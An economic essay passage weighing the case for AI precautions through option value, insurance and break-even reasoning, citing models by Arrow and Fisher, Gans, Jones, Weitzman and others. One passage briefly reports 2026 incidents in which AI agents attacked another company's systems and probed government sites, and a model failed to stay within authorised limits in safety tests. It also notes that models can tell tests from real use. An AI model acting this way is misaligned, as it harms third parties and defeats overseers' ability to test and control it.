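Many robust policies include a plan for changing course. A city might build a small reservoir now and enlarge it only if rainfall drops. This plan is worth more than the small reservoir alone because the city will know more about rainfall when it decides whether to enlarge it. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. People who want precautions against AI risk appeal to it when they argue that society can always deploy a powerful system later but may not be able to take it back.

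### The result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the result for a tract of wild land. A government can develop the land now, which is permanent, or leave it wild and decide again later. It doesn't yet know which use will turn out better, but it will know by the time of the second decision.

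A plain cost-benefit analysis takes the average future benefit of each use and picks the higher. This undervalues leaving the land wild, because a government that waits doesn't have to settle for the use that is better on average. It can see which use is better and choose that one. If W and D are the uncertain future benefits of wild and developed land, and E stands for expected value, the option value is

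E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

The first term is what the government can expect if it learns the facts before choosing. The second is what it can expect if it chooses now, based on averages. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion.

Option value counts in favour of waiting, but even when it is large, the early benefits of going ahead can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused the option value of preservation with its net benefit. They agree with him, however, that option value is not a separate benefit. If an estimate of the value of delay already allows for learning, adding a bonus for flexibility counts the same advantage twice.

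Irreversibility and learning favour caution most reliably when the choice is all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that they do so in more cases than economists generally recognise, but not in all. They may not when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

### A worked example

Suppose that deploying a new technology yields 100 points if it is safe and −200 if it is not, and that nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Waiting a year costs 10 points and reveals whether it is safe. If *q* is the probability that it is harmful, the expected values are:

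- deploying now: 100(1 − *q*) − 200*q* = 100 − 300*q*
- waiting, then deploying only if it is safe: 100(1 − *q*) − 10 = 90 − 100*q*

Waiting is better when 200*q* is greater than 10, so when *q* is above 5%.

| Chance of harm | Deploy now | Wait a year | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 89 | 2 |
| 20% | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 50% | −50 | 40 | 50 |
| 95% | −185 | −5 | 5 |

At 20%, a government that compared only deploying now, worth 40 points, with never deploying, worth 0, would deploy now and miss the option of waiting, worth 70. The option value is largest at a probability of one third, where deploying now and never deploying are equally good. It is small at both ends of the table, and so matters least to people who are already almost sure that AI is safe or almost sure that it is not, because the new information is unlikely to change what the government does.

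Waiting is the best choice at every probability from 5% to 90%. With the earlier range of 0.1% to 20%, the best choice depends on which end of the range one uses, and waiting would be better throughout only if it lost less than 0.2 points.

The case for waiting depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the government could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 20 points, deploying now would be worth 100 − 120*q*, and waiting would be better only when *q* was above 50%.

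Now suppose that the loss is permanent but a year of waiting reveals the answer only with probability λ. If the year reveals nothing, a government that puts the chance of harm at 20% will deploy anyway, because 40 points are better than none. The value of waiting is then

−10 + 80λ + 40(1 − λ) = 30 + 40λ

This is more than 40 only when λ is above 25%. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it loses 10 points and faces the same choice a year later. Someone who wants to delay AI therefore has to say what people would learn during the delay and how. They might not learn enough, given how often models can now distinguish a test from real use. A delay also doesn't produce research by itself, so somebody has to do it and pay for it.

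### What economic models of AI adoption find

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adding others as confidence grows.

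To illustrate, they assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and an average wait of 20 years if it is. By their formula, that probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years, and only about 3% of sectors should be using the new technology after 20. The starting probability is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so the specific dates deserve much less weight than the result that adoption should be gradual.

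If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption in the model for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay forfeits relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

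Private firms bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt a new technology sooner than is best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

But they also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use. In his two-period model, wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to show up before the second.

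Suppose the payoffs from the worked example apply in each period and later points count as much as earlier ones. If a government cannot learn as it goes, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If it can learn by doing and withdraw AI after one bad period, it should adopt AI at any chance below 50%, because taking the early risk gives it information about whether to continue.

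If it cannot withdraw AI, the effect depends on where it starts. At a 30% chance of harm, it should adopt AI at about 58% of the full scale in the first period, when without learning it would have gone all the way. At 35%, it should adopt AI at about 46% of the full scale, when without learning it would have done nothing. (The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper gives some different thresholds because of slips in the algebra, but they don't change the direction of his results.) He summarises the effect of learning on early adoption like this:

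| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More adoption | Less for an optimist, more for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI if no more information were coming.

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction for land. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without destroying any habitat. They thought the second kind of case was more common in environmental disputes. AI has both kinds. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make a weapon, but they are less likely to learn there how a social media algorithm, one of Gans's examples, will affect the behaviour of millions of users.

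His case for going ahead also depends on the harm growing with the scale of use. In the earlier example of a one-off deployment with a 20% chance of harm, suppose that a trial with a tenth of the users reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, delaying access for everyone else reduces the benefit by 9 points, to 91. If it is unsafe, the trial causes a loss of 20 points instead of 200. The trial is then worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 20, or about 69 points, compared with 40 for full deployment.

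But if a single copy of the system could do all the damage, the trial would risk the full 200 points and be worth only about 33. That is less than the value of immediate full deployment, because the trial delays the benefits without reducing the risk. Gans mainly has job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind. A small trial is a good way to learn about many such harms, but a poor way to find out whether a system would escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

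The best time to pause development for safety research is also disputed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early period of safety research with a later one of the same length. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but it may be out of date by the time much stronger models arrive. Waiting for those models is better only if they make safety research more productive and the early findings would have gone out of date. Even then, waiting may leave too much of the development unprotected or make the pause itself too dangerous.

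### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn the idea into a strategy for governments. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and they want governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
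2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for this, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They leave the first assumption to others to defend, and none of the four requires a probability of catastrophe. Their main proposals are that governments should:

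- require AI companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to a government agency, with independent audits later;
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law;
- share information between agencies and with allied governments;
- fund the testing of advanced models, in the United States by giving the existing federal testing centre a firm legal basis and more money;
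- protect the models themselves from theft;
- hire more experts than present rules require, perhaps with a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies;
- write rules that officials can update quickly.

Winter and Bullock expect these measures to burden companies very little. They say one American reporting rule, which the government proposed and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

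Arrow and Fisher's strategy keeps the option open by leaving the land undeveloped, whereas Winter and Bullock would let AI development continue and pay for the ability to intervene. Their approach avoids the losses from delay, but it works only if the government can act after the evidence appears and before the harm is permanent.

In the worked example, deploying now is worth 40 points at a 20% chance of harm. Suppose a government can give up 2 points to build the capacity to limit a loss of 200 points to 50, and that it acts in time with probability *r*. Deploying now is then worth 38 + 30*r*, so the capacity is worth building if *r* is above about 7%, a low threshold that makes preparation attractive. Even a government certain to act in time would get only 68 points, though, slightly less than the 70 from a year's delay that reliably revealed whether deployment would cause harm. Whether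 to prepare or delay therefore depends on how much the government would learn from a delay as well as on how quickly it could respond.

Winter and Bullock go beyond the modest conclusion and want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost many times over, but that depends on the size of the effect. A $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even only if success is worth $200 billion. Better oversight of a new industrial revolution could easily be worth that much, but "some positive impact" could also mean a small gain, such as a slightly better report. A government would also have to compare each programme with other ways of spending the money on the same problem.

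In a web version of the essay, Winter and Bullock write that optimists and pessimists may disagree about how to use the capacity "but they should agree on building it". Optimists have a reason to agree because an unprepared government may regulate badly if it suddenly becomes alarmed. Pessimists can treat reporting rules and expert staff as steps towards stricter measures, which Winter and Bullock think have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Some of Winter and Bullock's measures would also help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, so even people who reject the first assumption could support them.

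The agreement does not extend to the other half of the strategy, holding back on regulation for now. The web version also assumes that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The full essay does not list this assumption, but it still relies on the observation that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. Someone who thinks that AI is an exception, or that dangerous systems will arrive before the government is ready, has no reason to accept holding back on regulation.

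### When delay and regulation are hard to undo

Delaying deployment can do irreversible harm, though defenders of waiting usually treat delay as the reversible choice and deployment as the irreversible one. Patients who die while a useful medical technology is on hold do not benefit when it arrives, and a temporary restriction can become permanent.

The worked example can include a chance that the restriction stays in force even after the technology proves safe. At a 20% chance of harm, waiting is still better than deploying now if the chance of a permanent restriction is below about 38%. At a 10% chance of harm, that threshold falls to about 11%. The case for a delay therefore depends a good deal on whether the restriction would be lifted if the technology proved safe.

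Winter and Bullock accept that regulation tends to persist, which is one reason they oppose detailed rules now. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the underlying system apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law. A regulator could have updated it much faster, though voters have less control over regulators than over legislators.

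A decision not to regulate can also be hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it probably would not have repealed the ban or replaced the missing state rules.

Irreversibility counts both for and against restriction, so the advice to "keep the options open" does not settle which option to keep. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Legislatures can lift some restrictions, as Congress eventually did when it deregulated the airlines in 1978, but extinction is permanent. This difference favours precaution when the feared outcome is extinction and a legislature could lift the restriction. The case for precaution is much weaker when a broad restriction is aimed at harms from which people could recover.

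### Powers that a government might misuse

In Arrow and Fisher's model, an extra option never makes anyone worse off, because a single decision-maker with fixed aims can always decline to use it. But governments change, and officials may have aims the public does not share. A power that one government creates for emergencies can help the next one punish its opponents.

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list out of concern that such powers could be abused. They cite a contract dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its negotiating position. They add that a government might need those powers in a real emergency. They suggest limiting officials to AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and rely on elected bodies to supervise the agencies.

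Misuse can easily cancel the value of preparation. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a government with the new capacity might also wrongly shut down a safe technology and lose the 100 points it would have yielded. If the government has a 50% chance of acting in time when the danger is real, the capacity is worth having as long as the chance of a wrongful shutdown is below about 16%. If its chance of acting in time is only 10%, that limit falls to about 1%. An attempt to hold on to power could do much more harm than losing the technology, which would lower both limits.

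The measures that Winter and Bullock recommend are harder to abuse than the emergency powers they leave out, since an agency cannot do much damage by testing models well. But they mostly produce information. The containment abilities that Mengesha and colleagues found necessary only in existential scenarios are much closer to those emergency powers. A government that followed Winter and Bullock's list might see a catastrophe coming and still lack the legal authority to stop it. Adding that authority would make the option to act later more useful but also more dangerous.

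### Whether anyone will exercise the option

Being able to choose later has no value if nobody would ever use that ability. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. An option requires a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision still to make. A company that says it can always stop has an option in this sense only if it would actually consider stopping.

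One way to make this more likely is an *if-then commitment*, a rule that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. A company might promise that if one of its models can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will stop development until it has strengthened its security. The company accepts the rule while the sacrifice still seems remote. But the trigger tends to occur when the model is most valuable and competitors are close behind, so the company then has the strongest reason to change the rule.

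Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its influence while others build the same system. But the change removes the commitment in a close race, when several companies might be building dangerous systems at once.

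Six months later, two companies paused some training anyway. In August, after its agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

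In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

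These pauses are good evidence against the claim that no leading company will ever stop. Anthropic's case also suggests that a company may pause even when no pledge requires it. But the training pauses came after something had gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious failure is the catastrophe. The August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. The shelved release is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had access to the model. In every case, though, the company itself decided when to stop and what would justify starting again.

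A government can impose a pause on companies that would not choose one, but it may also abandon the pause when the drawbacks become clear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model how people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and propose an adaptive speed limit that changes as they learn. Among the robust policies they consider, it is the only one that a regulator could carry out without binding itself in advance, because the regulator would still want to follow it when the time came. An if-then commitment is more demanding, since it has to hold even if the people in charge no longer want to keep it.

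## The insurance argument

The insurance argument, unlike the argument for keeping options open, doesn't depend on anyone learning something later and acting on it. People buy insurance against losses that will probably never happen because they could not bear the loss if it came. A year without a fire doesn't make it foolish to have bought fire insurance. On this view, society should spend money on AI safety for the same reason.

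Suppose a household has $400,000 in wealth, including a $300,000 house, and the chance that a fire destroys the house is 0.1% a year. The expected loss is $300 a year. The insurer charges $450 to cover its own costs as well, so a household that cared only about its expected loss would refuse. Most households buy the insurance anyway, and this is reasonable because a dollar matters more to people who have just lost most of what they own. If the value of wealth rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, this household should be willing to pay up to about $550.

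People who compare AI safety to insurance may mean only that precautions cost less than the expected loss they prevent. Or they may mean that precautions, like fire insurance, are worth buying even when they cost more than that. The second claim depends on how closely the precautions resemble insurance, but even the first requires comparing their cost with the expected loss.

### The break-even probability

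Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* each year and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *c* a year and removes a share *r* of the risk, so the probability falls from *p* to (1 − *r*)*p*. The expected loss falls by *prL*. The precaution is worth its cost if *prL* is greater than *c*, so the break-even probability is

p* = c / (rL)

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. If the programme removes 1% of the risk, it breaks even when the annual probability of the catastrophe is 0.1%, but if it removes only 0.1% of the risk, that probability has to be 1%.

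For extinction, $100 trillion is a very low figure. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and at that price the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. The table shows the break-even probability for both values of *L*:

| Share of the risk removed by $1 billion a year | Loss of $100 trillion | Loss of $3,400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
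| 10% | 0.01% a year | 0.0003% a year |
| 1% | 0.1% a year | 0.003% a year |
| 0.1% | 1% a year | 0.03% a year |
| 0.01% | 10% a year | 0.3% a year |

The argument depends equally on *r* and *p*, though the debate is nearly all about *p*. The median forecasts of extinction from the 2022 tournament, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.04% a year for the AI experts and 0.005% for the superforecasters. With the larger loss, the programme has to remove about 0.08% of the risk to be worthwhile on the experts' figure, and about 0.6% on the superforecasters'. There is no similar tournament for what a billion dollars of safety research would achieve, and estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

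Estimating *p* and *r* separately and multiplying them is also a mistake. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to control. If it is very hard, the risk is 10% and the programme removes 0.1% of it. If it is fairly easy, the risk is 0.1% and the programme removes 10% of it. The average risk and the average share removed are both about 5%, and multiplying them suggests that the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.25 percentage points. But it lowers it by only 0.01 points in either case. Someone who argues from a high estimate of the danger therefore has to say how much the programme would help if the danger were that great.

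### How prevention differs from insurance

Fire insurance pays out after a fire without changing the chance of one. Work on AI risk pays nobody after a catastrophe, but tries to make one less likely or less severe. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called lowering the probability of a loss *self-protection* and lowering its size *self-insurance*. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives the examples of stronger locks, which make a burglary less likely, and sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire. Good brakes make a car crash both less likely and less severe.

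Research on keeping AI systems under human control is mostly self-protection. Plans for restoring a power grid after an AI-enabled cyberattack are self-insurance, as are most of the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

The analogy with an ordinary policy is weak in two other ways. Without the loss records that insurers use, nobody can check whether the premium is fair. Insurance also moves money to the situation in which people need it most, but after extinction there is nobody to receive it. Even for lesser losses, money may be a poor substitute for what was lost. Cook and Graham, economists who extended Ehrlich and Becker's work, pointed out that the theory covered goods that people can replace in a market but hardly dealt with irreplaceable ones.

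These differences affect the more ambitious claim, that society should pay more than the expected loss because it is averse to risk. Risk aversion always increases the amount worth spending on reliable self-insurance, but Courbage and colleagues explain that it may not increase the amount worth spending on self-protection.

Suppose a risk-averse person has 100 points of wealth, values wealth by its logarithm, and faces a 10% chance of losing 90 points. This person would pay up to about 21 points to remove the risk completely, while someone who went by expected value would pay only 9. If a precaution instead lowered the chance of the loss from 60% to 50%, the person who goes by expected value would again pay 9, but the risk-averse person would pay only about 3.5. The risk-averse person would pay less because paying for prevention makes the worst outcome worse if the prevention fails. The loss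 would still have an even chance of happening, and it would leave this person with 6.5 points instead of 10.

Whether risk aversion favours prevention therefore depends on how likely the loss is. In this example, it favours very small reductions in the risk only when the chance of the loss is below about 17%. Courbage and colleagues describe similar thresholds in more general models, which vary with people's preferences. When the chance is around one half, people who like to keep savings in case of future trouble spend less on prevention than people who are indifferent to risk. They spend more if they pay for the prevention well before the loss could occur, as with AI safety research. Unreliable self-insurance has the same drawback as prevention, because someone whose sprinkler fails in a fire loses both the house and the money spent on the sprinkler.

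Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are low enough that risk aversion counts in favour of prevention. If people would survive the catastrophe, some of the money might be better kept for recovery. This doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to need the money. But how much is worth spending on preventing extinction depends on how people value their lives compared with their income, which can't be worked out from the example of the house.

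### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

A different argument for a large premium comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the most extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis when people do not know how a system works.

Ignorance about a system makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would seem if the system were well understood. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the true standard deviation is twice as large, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,600. More data would help, but extreme events are rare, so data about them accumulate slowly. Weitzman showed that some of this extra probability can remain however carefully people learn from the evidence.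 Statisticians say that a distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme.

How much extreme losses add to the expected loss depends on whether their probabilities fall faster than the losses grow. Suppose a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion contributes $0.1 trillion to the expected loss. If each tenfold larger loss is a twentieth as likely as the one before, the contributions are $0.1 trillion, $0.05 trillion, $0.025 trillion and so on, which add up to $0.2 trillion. If each is a fifth as likely, the contributions are $0.1 trillion, $0.2 trillion, $0.4 trillion and so on, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem. He also argued that fat tails can outweigh discounting, the usual practice of giving less weight to losses in the distant future.

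The economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. He argued that an infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and no limit on how bad the outcome can be. If the losses in the example are capped at $10,000 trillion, the expected loss is $3.1 trillion, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose their probability distributions.

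Evidence on how often the conditions hold is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Estimates from two of three widely used climate models did not support the theorem. Those from the third supported it when the discount rate was low, and a collection of previously published estimates gave it qualified support. No comparable set of models exists for AI.

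Nordhaus convincingly objects to the infinite result, but much of Weitzman's concern remains. In the capped example, the worst outcome has a probability of only 0.016% but accounts for more than half of the expected loss. The argument therefore shows why the tail matters, but anyone setting the premium would still have to estimate that small probability and the point at which losses stop.

An infinite expected loss also does not support the case for modest precautions. If the loss were infinite, it would be worth spending any sum on a measure that reduced the risk at all, so a government could not use the calculation to choose a good measure over a nearly useless one.

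### Jones's estimate of the premium

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) estimates how much society should pay, starting with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many AI experts put the catastrophic risk from AI at least that high. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, that valuation would justify spending 5% to 10% of income every year, provided the spending removed the whole risk.

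Jones then builds a model in which it may not. Society spends an amount *x* over a period of years, and at the end everyone either dies or lives on. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. (The population is set to 1 here for simplicity.) In the baseline case:

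- the risk without any spending is 1%;
- half of that risk is removable;
- spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part;
- the danger comes after ten years;
- future generations count for nothing.

The baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
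|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to the present one | 29.5% |

Because the right values are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones again concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. He told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

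The baseline figure in the March 2025 draft is hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones uses. He calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 6% a year, yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% a year, which eliminates only two-thirds of the removable risk. The model seems to count ten years of lower consumption as one. If so, the corrected optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, because even the most effective spending in the model removes only about 0.35 percentage points of risk for each year's worth of GDP spent, and by his figures that reduction is worth about 40% of what it costs.

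The corrected result doesn't justify spending nothing on AI safety, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the thousandth. By the break-even formula, with a one-off risk of 1% and a loss of $3,400 trillion, a single payment of $1 billion is worthwhile if it removes about 0.003% of the risk. Jones's baseline implies that it removes about 0.001%. Nobody has measured how productive early research is, but in a small field it might well be ten times as productive as that, which would make the payment worthwhile.

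The argument also depends heavily on the probabilities. Jones draws the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so half of his runs have a risk above 1%. A critic who thinks the risk is probably below 0.1% would reject that range, and Jones's model gives zero spending at 0.1% even without the correction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that such studies assume an AI with the wrong aims would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

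*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches an even larger figure than Jones's average. It finds that a society that put the risk at only about 1%, the estimate it attributes to LeCun, should still be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. But the calculation assumes that the payment makes AI certainly safe, which means that *r* is 100% in the break-even formula. The result is therefore the most that society should pay for complete safety, and does not show that 10% of consumption, or any other sum, would buy it.

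### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Jones's baseline leaves out future generations, and others have argued that governments should be able to do the same. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) object to the longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If all those future lives count fully, they argue, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for tiny reductions in existential risk, and a democratic government cannot adopt such a policy.

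Proponents of the insurance argument say that the case for preventing catastrophes does not need to rely on concern for future generations. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide which road improvements or pollution rules are worth their cost, and applying the same method to catastrophes would justify spending much more than they do now. For example, a programme that lowered the chance of everyone in the United States dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, so the programme would be worth funding at any cost below that, even without counting benefits to future generations.

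One reply is that governments could also consider the future without going to extremes, since many people would think it especially terrible for one generation to end humanity. Shulman and Thornley could accept this as an additional reason for the same spending. Their argument makes the case for precaution depend less on disputed ethics, but no less on estimates. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the illustration could come from removing a tenth of a 1% risk or a hundredth of a 10% risk, and an official would have to defend both the baseline risk and the share removed to a sceptical finance ministry. If the ministry had only a range for the risk, the programme would have to be worth its cost even at the low end, like the cheap flood barrier.

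### What society spends now

Total spending on AI safety is hard to determine. AI companies do much of the work and do not usually publish separate accounts for it. People also disagree about what to include. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers.

The published comparisons are correspondingly rough. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, converts Jones's shares of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States and claims that actual spending is more than a thousand times too low. That would put actual spending below $290 million a year using the lower figure, or below $1.5 billion using the higher one, but the post is weak evidence for either. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI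 publications are about safety, which measures papers rather than spending.

Society very likely spends far less than 1% of GDP on AI safety. Whether that is too little depends on what the next billion dollars would achieve. A very small budget is some evidence that good projects still lack money. It could also mean that there are too few trained researchers to use more money well, in which case a sudden increase would achieve less per dollar than the existing budget does.

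### Paying several premiums at once

AI is one of many possible catastrophes, and the insurance argument could be made for each. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government cannot judge them one at a time. Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen unless prevented, and each would halve future consumption. In their example, society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both. If each costs 35% to prevent, each is worth preventing when considered alone. But after paying for one, people are poorer and feel any further sacrifice more. The best policy is to prevent one and accept the other, even though preventing both is better than preventing neither.

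The danger from one catastrophe also makes it more valuable to prevent the other. Society would pay 40% to prevent one of the two, but only 33% if the other didn't exist, because the other could make people poorer and a loss hurts poorer people more. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, Loubergé and Peter, 2017) likewise finds that adding a second risk, which nobody can influence, increases the best level of prevention for the first. So other dangers are a reason to spend more on AI safety if nobody can reduce them, but may be a reason to spend less if society is already paying to prevent them.

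Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption worth giving up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share that preventing it actually costs. If η, which measures aversion to risk, is above 1, they convert these into a benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and a cost K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. A government should then choose the set of catastrophes for which

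(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

is largest. Starting with the most worthwhile and working down the list can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the best single choice is the first, but the best policy overall is to prevent the other two and leave the first alone.

The same thing happens with small premiums if there are enough of them. Suppose a government faces a long list of catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Preventing any one of them passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. With η at 2, the government should prevent only 17 of them, at a total cost of about 23% of consumption. With η at 4, which means a stronger aversion to risk, it should prevent only six.

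Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real dangers, not including AI, using very rough figures. With η at 2, a government should act against a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not against earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should act against a climate catastrophe but no longer against bioterrorism or storms. A climate catastrophe is unlikely but very severe in their figures, so a strong aversion to risk raises its priority. The same would probably be true of an AI catastrophe, though its priority would depend on estimates even less certain than theirs.

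The result is a much bigger problem for large premiums than for small ones. A thousand precautions at $1 billion a year each would together cost about 1% of world output, too little for this interaction to matter much, so a modest AI safety budget can be justified without a complete list of the world's dangers. A proposal to spend 8% or 16% of GDP on AI alone does require such a list, because it would change how much society could afford to spend on pandemics and nuclear war. A government that considered AI by itself would also undervalue spending that helps with more than one danger. Better detection of new diseases, for example, protects people whether a virus comes from an animal, a laboratory or someone who used AI to design it.

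## The charge of Pascalian reasoning

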